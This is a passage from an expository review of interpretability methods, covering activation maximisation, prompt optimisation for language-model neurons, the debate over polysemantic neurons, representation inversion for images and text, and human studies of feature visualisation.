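The formula above usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns, partly because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each ranges from 0 to 1, and the activation rises or falls by 0.01 per unit change in any value. Changing every value by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the activation, increases it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. The change to the image is hardly visible, but it could raise the activation more than a real object would. Adversarial examples, slightly altered images that a network misclassifies, rely on the same sensitivity.

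The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many layers shrink the image by skipping positions or combining neighbouring values. Working backwards through such a layer gives some pixels larger derivatives than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues consider this an important cause of the noise but say that nobody fully understands it.

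As with shuffled features, the difficulty is extrapolation. Photographs consist mostly of broad areas of light and dark, and the network never had to handle such noise in training. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) for unrealistic images:

x* = the x with the largest value of a(x) − λR(x)

The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much activation to give up for a more natural image. No exact formula defines "natural", so each penalty or constraint also biases the image in ways that don't come from the unit.

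### Norms, smoothness and random shifts

The simplest penalty is the squared norm, the sum of the squares of all the pixel values. For a unit that is a plain weighted sum, a(x) = w·x, the best image is then x* = w/(2λ). The penalty stops the pixel values from growing without limit and favours low contrast, but the image has the same pattern as the weights, however noisy that is.

A smoothness penalty reduces the noise directly. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. A simple version adds up the squared differences. A row of ten pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 has nine jumps, so its penalty is 9. A single sharp edge from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1, but a gradual change in nine equal steps has a penalty of only 9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11. The penalty therefore removes noise but also blurs edges, even if the unit responds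 to edges. Other researchers blurred the image after every step, with a similar effect, and later used filters that smooth flat areas while preserving edges.

Also in 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues began shifting the image at random before each step. The search then looks for an image with a high average activation over many small transformations τ:

x* = the x with the largest value of E[a(τ(x))]

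A checkerboard may raise a unit's activation when its light squares fall on certain pixels and lower it when the image shifts by one pixel, so its average effect across shifts is zero. A dog's face still looks like a face after the same shift. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. These transformations favour patterns that raise the activation at many positions and angles, but they hide a unit's dependence on fine detail in an exact place.

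### Searching through a generator

Nguyen and colleagues replaced these hand-made rules with a second neural network, a generator G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search changes the code y instead of the pixels:

y* = the y with the largest value of a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Both networks stay fixed. The derivative passes from the unit back to the image and then through the generator G to the code, so the search can only find images that G can produce.

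Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer image classifier. Each reconstruction had to resemble the original photograph, produce similar activations and be classified as real by a third network trained to detect fakes. Nguyen and colleagues used a small penalty (λ = 0.005) and kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs.

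The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, but their quality depended on how well the two networks matched. They were best when the network under study was CaffeNet itself, and still good for a scene classifier with nearly the same architecture. They were worse for GoogLeNet and especially ResNet, which have quite different architectures. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the greater depth of these networks may also have weakened the gradient.

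An analyst cannot easily tell which details of such an image come from the unit and which from the generator. A realistic beak may appear because the unit responds to beaks, or because the generator always draws a beak on a bird. The analyst's taste also influences the result. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings such as the step size by picking the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

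### Changing the coordinates of the image

Olah and colleagues wanted to suppress noise without a second network. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). Their search adjusts the waves rather than the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

z contains the numbers the search changes, w scales each frequency, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so w is larger for low frequencies.

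Plain gradient ascent applies the scaling twice, once when the derivative passes back to z and again when z becomes an image. If w is 10 times as large for a broad wave as for a fine one, the same derivative changes the broad wave 100 times as much. Large shapes therefore form before the noise can build up. Olah and colleagues also transform the colours so that red, green and blue no longer rise and fall together.

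Unlike a penalty, this change of coordinates doesn't move the activation's peaks. It only affects which peak the search approaches and how quickly. With enough steps, noise can still appear if the gradient consistently points towards it. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps and the search still hadn't converged, so the image depends partly on when the analyst stops.

Researchers disagree about how well this works on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it fails on modern architectures however many random transformations they add. They made ten images for each of 1,000 classes with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. But Zhu and Cangelosi obtained red and black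 spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" from both a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. The transformer's images were diffuse and lacked clear outlines, so the two groups may disagree mainly about what counts as success.

### MACO

Fel and colleagues' own method is magnitude constrained optimisation, or MACO. It separates each wave into a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its light and dark bands lie:

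z = r · exp(iφ)

MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this division because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Noise can't dominate the image, because the fine waves can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, so a norm penalty is unnecessary. The method needs no λ, optimises half as many numbers and uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

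MACO also records which parts of the image had the largest derivatives during the search and makes the other parts transparent. This helps because the constraint requires the image to contain waves of every size, as an average photograph does, even if the unit responds best to a plain blue surface or a single set of stripes.

An image with natural magnitudes can look unnatural. With random phases, it looks something like clouds, and many arrangements of phases correspond to no possible scene. A MACO image can still repeat the same eye or wheel across the picture, since every copy may add to the activation.

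### Matching real activations instead of maximising one

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, try to prevent such repetition by giving up the search for a maximum. They look for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed as they are for real images. For a class, the reference images are random photographs from that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the parts of training photographs that activate it most. The method works as follows:

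1. Run the reference images through the network. For each channel in a few chosen layers, sort the activations from highest to lowest and average the sorted lists.
2. Sort the generated image's activations in the same channel, and pair the highest with the highest, the second with the second and so on.
3. Change the image to reduce the average squared difference between the pairs.

Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions, and the reference values are 4, 2 and 0. Pairing them in order of size matches 5 with 4, 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. An image that repeats the same pattern everywhere might have an activation of 5 at all three positions. A search for the maximum would select it over the first image, but its loss is higher, at (1 + 9 + 25)/3 = 11.7.

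Matching real images brings back the problem of the lawn mower on grass. If most photographs that activate a beak detector also contain grass, the activations to be matched include those for grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the chosen unit in that image. The result depends on the method used to calculate the scores. When they visualise a class without these scores, the class's logit doesn't appear in the loss. The image then shows what the network's layers detect in photographs with that label, which may include things that don't affect the classification.

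VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make an image of a class and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds for a class. VITAL keeps the norm and smoothness penalties as minor terms. Sorting discards the positions of the activations, which may be one reason VITAL, like the other methods, has trouble with complicated spatial arrangements.

### Sampling instead of searching

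Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of the unit. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q and is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

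q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0, q is the distribution of natural images. A larger β gives more weight to images that activate the unit, and the analyst sets β to reach the level m.

For example, suppose a unit responds to wheels, and there are only three kinds of photographs:

| Photograph | Activation | Share of natural images | Share after keeping only activations above 1 | Share after reweighting with β = 1.2 |
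|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wheel | 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| Partly hidden wheel | 2 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| Whole wheel | 4 | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Both selections have an average activation of 2.2. The reweighted one is closer to natural images, with a divergence of 1.5 compared with 2.3, and it contains more whole wheels.

The fourth column of the table shows two biases that Zhou and colleagues find in methods that search a data set for images above a threshold. Most selected images barely exceed the threshold, because weaker activations are more common than strong ones. A small change in the threshold can also change the selection abruptly. Raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 removes all the partly hidden wheels, while a small change in β shifts the shares only slightly. If the analyst keeps only the few strongest images instead, the result depends on which extreme cases the data set happens to contain.

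One criticism of activation maximisation concerns its penalised objective. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore takes the place of p(x), the distribution of natural images, but it favours smooth images, which aren't the same as natural ones. Even with a perfect p(x), the most probable image can look different from almost every image drawn from the distribution. If every pixel varies independently around grey according to a normal distribution, the most probable image is uniformly grey, but practically every random draw is speckled.

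Other recent methods search for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that strongly activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can only specify what words can describe, but a unit may respond to a texture or shape that has no name.

Zhou and colleagues sample from q using a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the finished image. They calculate the unit's activation on this estimate and move the unfinished image slightly along the gradient of that activation. They call the method energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling and tried it on DINOv3, a large vision model.

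The diffusion model only approximates the distribution of natural images, and like Nguyen and colleagues' generator, it adds details that don't come from the unit. An analyst can at least set β to 0 to see what the diffusion model produces without the unit's influence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the analysed model responds to, and that sampling is slower and needs more memory than optimisation. The constraint applies only to the average, so nearly a third of the samples in the wheel example contain no wheel.

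### Why text is harder

The search can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but it can't do the same with text because language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the search could adjust gradually. But the optimised embeddings usually lie between those of real tokens, and replacing them with the nearest real ones can eliminate the activation they produced.

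Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation, gives a prompt t of n tokens the score

L(t) = f(t) − λ × (1/n) Σ −ln P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

The first term is the unit's activation. The second is the cross-entropy, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to each token given the ones before it. This term plays the same role as the penalty for unnatural images. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 9, and a more fluent one has 8 and 5. The more fluent prompt scores higher if λ is above 0.5.

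No single λ suits every unit, so the method uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 and keeps one prompt for each:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate which tokens would raise the score most at each position, and list the best 512.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at a random position with one from its list.
4. Run all 256 variants through the model, and keep the best one for each value of λ.
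5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt to escape from local peaks.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The resulting prompts range from fluent text with moderate activations to gibberish with high activations.

Thompson and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They searched for prompts that would make "dog" the most likely next token without using the word. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", for which the logit for "dog" was 0.97 higher than for any other token. A version with a difference of 4.57 began "canine not running" and continued with fragments of punctuation and code.

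They studied one neuron in more detail with 60 separate runs. It responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to unusual combinations such as "ie for example", which an analyst would be unlikely to find in ordinary text. But the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and below about 5 the neuron also responded to many prompts unrelated to examples. A single run could therefore have missed what the neuron mainly responds to.

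Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reverse the order by starting with a description. AI agents run experiments on a neuron and describe in words what activates it. A language model then writes new text from the description. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, such text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The text is readable from the start, and it tests the description, since text written from a wrong description should fail to activate the neuron. However, this approach can miss triggers that nobody would think of describing, such as the odd combinations that Thompson and colleagues found.

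### Neurons with several meanings

One image can't show everything a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues generate several at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. A single image for one channel seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied images showed that the channel responds mostly to fur texture, and photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The extra term can also add irrelevant details, because adding an unrelated eye is an easy way to make one image differ from the rest.

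Activation maximisation on another unit in the same network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more learned features than it has neurons, so unrelated features have to share neurons.

If this is right, combinations of neurons may be better units than single neurons. Suppose cats activate neurons 1 and 2 equally, while cars activate only neuron 1. Maximising neuron 1 may produce either a cat or a car, but maximising neuron 1 minus neuron 2 favours cars. Any such weighted sum is a direction in activation space, and the search can maximise a direction in the same way as a neuron. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons.

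A sparse autoencoder is a way to find useful directions. This second network turns the activations h of a layer into a much longer list s, then reconstructs h from it:

s = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Ds + c

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ s_k. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of s at 0. Each entry should then represent one learned feature, and the analyst can maximise its value as the activation. Zhou and colleagues used units from a variant of this design in DINOv3. But the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so the analyst is partly studying another model.

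### The case for single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour is mostly unnecessary. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About another 7 percent had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages.

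Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, the source of the best-known polysemantic neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape found in both. Its synthetic images may therefore have been accurate, and researchers may have misread them by naming the objects instead of looking for a common shape. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 to architectural problems in its later layers. In improved architectures of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

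Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to a language model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the token "John" more likely in questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel. Activation maximisation might produce text about passwords or about the Bible, and the neuron would look polysemantic even though it makes the same token more likely in both cases.

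In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. The same neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so a search for its highest activation would miss this role. The analyst therefore has to minimise each neuron's activation as well as maximise it.

Extreme activations are at least a sensible place to look for what a unit responds to. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations to zero for each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest. A synthetic input may still produce activations well beyond the strongest that occur in real text.

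*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks more than 99.99 percent of what happens inside the leading models is still a mystery to researchers. These objections concern whole networks more than individual neurons, and a model made of readable neurons could still be too large to understand.

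Activation maximisation needs a separate search for each neuron, so the number of neurons also matters in practice. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Thompson and colleagues point out that a single pass through a large data set can collect the strongest real examples for thousands of neurons, so synthesis makes better use of computation when the analyst has only a few units to study.

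## What can be recovered by inverting a network's representation?

Inversion, unlike activation maximisation, starts from a real input, such as a photograph of a flamingo. The analyst records the activations the photograph produces in one layer, which are the photograph's representation Φ(x), and asks which inputs would have produced them.

Suppose a layer takes the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1, and keeps only the larger value, so Φ(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). If the recorded value is 1, one pixel has a brightness of 1 and the other could have any brightness in the range. The possible inputs all share the maximum, which the layer has kept, but differ in which pixel is brighter and in the value of the other one, which the layer has discarded.

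### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and use gradient descent to find the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

Here x₀ is the original photograph, and the search receives only its representation. The first term measures how much the two representations differ. The second penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, as in activation maximisation. Repeating the search gives several reconstructions of the same photograph.

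"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" inverted every processing step of a close copy of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, for 100 photographs that were not in its training data. The first few steps lost almost nothing. The photographs remained recognisable through all five convolutional layers but became fuzzier. The next layers are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives input from the whole image. Reconstructions from these layers contained parts similar to those in the photographs, but arranged differently. The reconstruction of a flamingo photograph from the last layer, which consists of 1,000 class scores, showed several copies of the flamingo at different positions and sizes.

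Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the error as the distance between the representations of the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between those of two different photographs. The error was 8.5 percent for the last layer and rarely much above 20 percent for other layers. But a small error doesn't mean the reconstruction looks like the original. With a penalty 100 times weaker, the error for the last layer fell to 5.3 percent, while very weak penalties gave images that hardly resembled natural photographs.

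### Training a second network to invert the first

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a second network, the decoder, on pairs of photographs and representations. The decoder g minimises

E‖x − g(Φ(x))‖²

It has to give the same answer c for all photographs with the same representation. If m is the average of these photographs, then

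E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

The error is smallest when c = m, so an ideal decoder returns the average of the natural images that could have produced the representation, weighted by how common they are. In the two-pixel example, suppose half of the real images are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). The decoder returns (0.5, 0.5), which is not a real image and has a representation of 0.5 instead of 1. Blur therefore indicates what the layer has discarded, and the details that stay sharp are those the possible images share.

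Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The decoder recovered the colours and rough outlines of the photograph even from the class scores. The class probabilities are enough too, because they determine the scores up to a constant added to all of them. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple green or blue, the reconstructions changed colour accordingly. Setting the five highest scores to zero made little difference, so most of the information was in the scores of the unlikely classes.

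Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the late layers lost colour and position. A likely reason is that the search accepts any image whose activations nearly match the target, and a large colour change may alter them only slightly. The decoder learns to use these slight differences.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) later compared the methods in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* by two errors, one between pixels and one between activations. Each error is a percentage of the average such distance between two different test images. The combined decoder in the table learned to match both pixels and activations and to produce realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues used this type of decoder as their generator.

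| Method | First fully connected layer: pixels | First fully connected layer: activations | Class scores: pixels | Class scores: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 80% | 19% | 84% | 9% |
| Decoder trained on pixels (2015) | 51% | not reported | 58% | not reported |
| Combined decoder (2016) | 55% | 48% | 63% | 29% |

For comparison, always returning the average of all photographs would give a pixel error of about 71 percent, because the squared distance between two random images is on average twice the variance. The search has a higher pixel error than this, although its activations match best. The 2015 decoder's error of 58 percent means it recovers roughly a third of the variance in pixel values from the class scores. By the same calculation, it recovers about half from the first fully connected layer and three quarters from the last convolutional layer, where its error was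 35 percent.

Pixel error also favours blurry images. For a pattern of black and white stripes, a uniformly grey image has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width, even though the shifted stripes look much more like the original.

### Details that the representation did not contain

A detail in a reconstruction may come from the representation, or from the penalty or decoder that filled in what was missing. In their first paper, for example, Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG, a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image, which they calculated from greyscale photographs. HOG contained no information about colour, but the decoder often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly because it had learned their usual colours from its training photographs. It left some people grey and occasionally chose the wrong colour.

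Training the decoder to produce realistic images can make this harder to notice. When Dosovitskiy and Brox left out the requirement to match activations, the 2016 decoder produced sharp images of objects that weren't in the original photographs.

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, assume that a decoder has to invent some of the detail. Their method uses the activations to predict the mean and spread of a normal distribution over compressed versions of the image. A network adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion then turns a sample from this distribution into a realistic image in several steps, each guided by the activations. Each sample gives a different image, so an analyst can compare the images to see which details the activations do not determine. However, the predicted spread reflects errors in the predicted mean as well as lost information.

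Perera and colleagues tested the method on 4,474 photographs and five recent vision networks, including the transformer DINOv3. CLIP, a model that had no part in the inversion, gave the reconstruction the same label as the original in 79 to 81 percent of cases. They then compressed the activations of one network, ConvNeXt, so heavily that much of the image information was lost, although the network's own accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Another model's score for finding and outlining the original objects in the reconstructions fell from 65.9 to 37.7 percent. The reconstructions still looked realistic, scoring 10 on a standard measure of realism where lower is better, compared with 157 for a simple decoder. A realistic image is therefore weak evidence that the activations contained its details.

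A control can help show what the method itself contributes. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) passes activations backwards through a vision transformer and corrects them between layers. With trained corrections, the resulting images had an average correlation of 0.217 with 185 photographs of pets. Untrained corrections, the control, also produced images with visible contrast, but the correlation was only 0.009.

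A failed inversion is also hard to interpret. *Readout Representation* (2025) inverted CLIP's activations by optimisation and often obtained an image of a single colour. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used trained decoders to recover recognisable images from several CLIP models, so the single-colour images probably resulted from a failure of the optimisation rather than missing information.

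### Comparing what vision transformers keep

Allakhverdov and colleagues compared networks by training the same type of decoder to invert each one, using 115,000 photographs. They focused on SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals than those from SigLIP at all four image sizes tested (p < 0.01).

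For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, both networks produce 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 activations, exactly the number of colour values in the image. The difference therefore can't come from the size of the representation. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute it to the training tasks, though SigLIP2 was also trained on captions in more languages. They used both CLIP and SigLIP2 to measure how close the reconstructions were to the originals. Measuring with SigLIP2 could be biased towards its own reconstructions, but CLIP gave the same result.

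They also looked for a single transformation that would swap red and blue in any image. From 1,024 photographs and their colour-swapped copies, they calculated an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) to turn the activations of each original into those of its copy. When they applied it to the activations of new photographs, the decoder produced images with red and blue swapped. The decoder was not trained on the swapped copies, so it is unlikely to have produced the swap by itself.

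### Can two texts have the same hidden state?

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. In the usual design, this state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. If two prompts had the same state for their last token, nobody could tell from that state which prompt the model had received.

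Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. For two different prompts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between the last states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The components of common language models are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. For example, θ² − θ is zero only when θ is 0 or 1. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters for which h is not zero, so h is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that the prompts stay separate, with probability 1,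 after any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

The proof assumes exact real numbers and doesn't show how far apart the states are. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two equal states in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the final layer. *TIDE* (2026) reports that certain pairs of tokens have almost identical states through most layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and separate only near the end.

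Rounding can merge such states. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. The hardest prompts to separate also moved closer together as prompts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights rather than its activations.

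### Recovering a prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer:

1. Try a token in the first position and compute its hidden state.
2. If this matches the recorded state, keep the token. Otherwise try another, using the gradient to choose likely candidates.
3. Move to the next position and repeat, with the recovered tokens in front.

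GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a prompt of 20 tokens requires at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of this length exactly, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense, but it requires the model's weights and the states at every position. The proof implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

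*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a method that adjusts an embedding, not restricted to those of real tokens, until it produces a hidden state close to the target, then tests the nearest real tokens. The method recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5 percent with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and made no errors on the prompts used to compare the two methods.

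Both methods can check a token by running it through the model. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, correct prompts reproduced the recorded states almost perfectly, while a wrong token caused a jump in the error that was visible without the original text. An image decoder has no comparable check, because many different images can fit the activations about equally well.

Recovering a prompt from a model's outputs is less certain. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) train an inverter to recover the prompt from the probabilities that a model assigns to every next token over several steps. The model calculates these probabilities from a much shorter hidden state, so a linear map can compress them without losing information, which lets the inverter use more steps.

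Other inverters receive only the generated text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes two tasks: recovering a user's prompt from a single answer, and recovering a system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) from many answers. "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the largest city in France" can both produce "Paris", so an inverter given only this answer has to estimate which question is more likely. As with images, that estimate depends on its training data.

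### From one input to the whole network

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) classifies inversion as a method for explaining individual inputs. A single reconstruction of a flamingo shows only what the network kept of that photograph. But inversion becomes a global method when the analyst repeats it over many inputs and measures what each layer keeps and loses on average, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did with 100 photographs.

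A natural measure of how much a representation loses is a trained decoder's average squared error on held-out data, divided by the variance of the inputs. With an ideal decoder, this ratio is the share of the variance that the representation leaves undetermined. A real decoder makes additional errors, so the measured ratio is an upper limit on that share, apart from sampling error. Like a surrogate's overall fidelity, this average can hide differences between groups of inputs or between properties such as colour and position.

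When a prompt can be recovered exactly from a language model's hidden states, those states retain all the information in it. Distances between states are more informative than a list of what the states retain, because distances show how much a given difference between prompts changes the representation.

Even then, the network may not use the information it keeps. If an analyst can recover an applicant's age from a hidden layer of the bank's model, the layer contains the age, but the decision may not depend on it.

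## Do synthetic inputs show how a network handles real ones?

Activation maximisation describes a unit with a synthetic image, but people mostly want to know how the unit responds to real photographs. If the synthetic image shows fur, a photograph of a dog should activate the unit more strongly than one of a car. Researchers have tested whether people who see synthetic images predict such differences correctly.

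### Predicting a unit's response to photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw one photograph that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that produced the stronger activation. The only clues were reference images showing what activates the channel most and least, which were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

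In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the synthetic images did help them predict how a channel responds to real ones. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, more than halved the errors. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

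A second experiment with 23 people gave the same overall result. Participants who knew about feature visualisation or convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. In the first experiment, choosing channels that seemed especially easy to interpret made no significant difference either. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by using photographs with extreme activations, so these scores are close to the best people can achieve with such images.

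Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), has 6.8 million parameters and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million images. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

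People given photographs as references were right about 80 percent of the time, whichever network the units came from. Their accuracy did not improve with larger networks or more training data, and it was lower for the two newest designs than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Zimmermann and colleagues made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. For the other seven networks, photographs were more useful than synthetic images. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but photographs still worked much better for both.

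The synthetic images may have disadvantaged newer networks, because researchers had refined the method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting the search for each unit until the images activated the units to a comparable degree. The results with photographs, which don't depend on these settings, also showed no gain from scale.

### Answering by elimination

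A participant can choose the right photograph without understanding the unit. If the images that activate the unit least show maize, and one of the two photographs also shows maize, the other is probably the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These show almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants should have been right half the time. The 62 people tested on a ResNet-50 were right in 60.0 percent of trials, and the 46 tested on a vision transformer were right in 53.6 percent.

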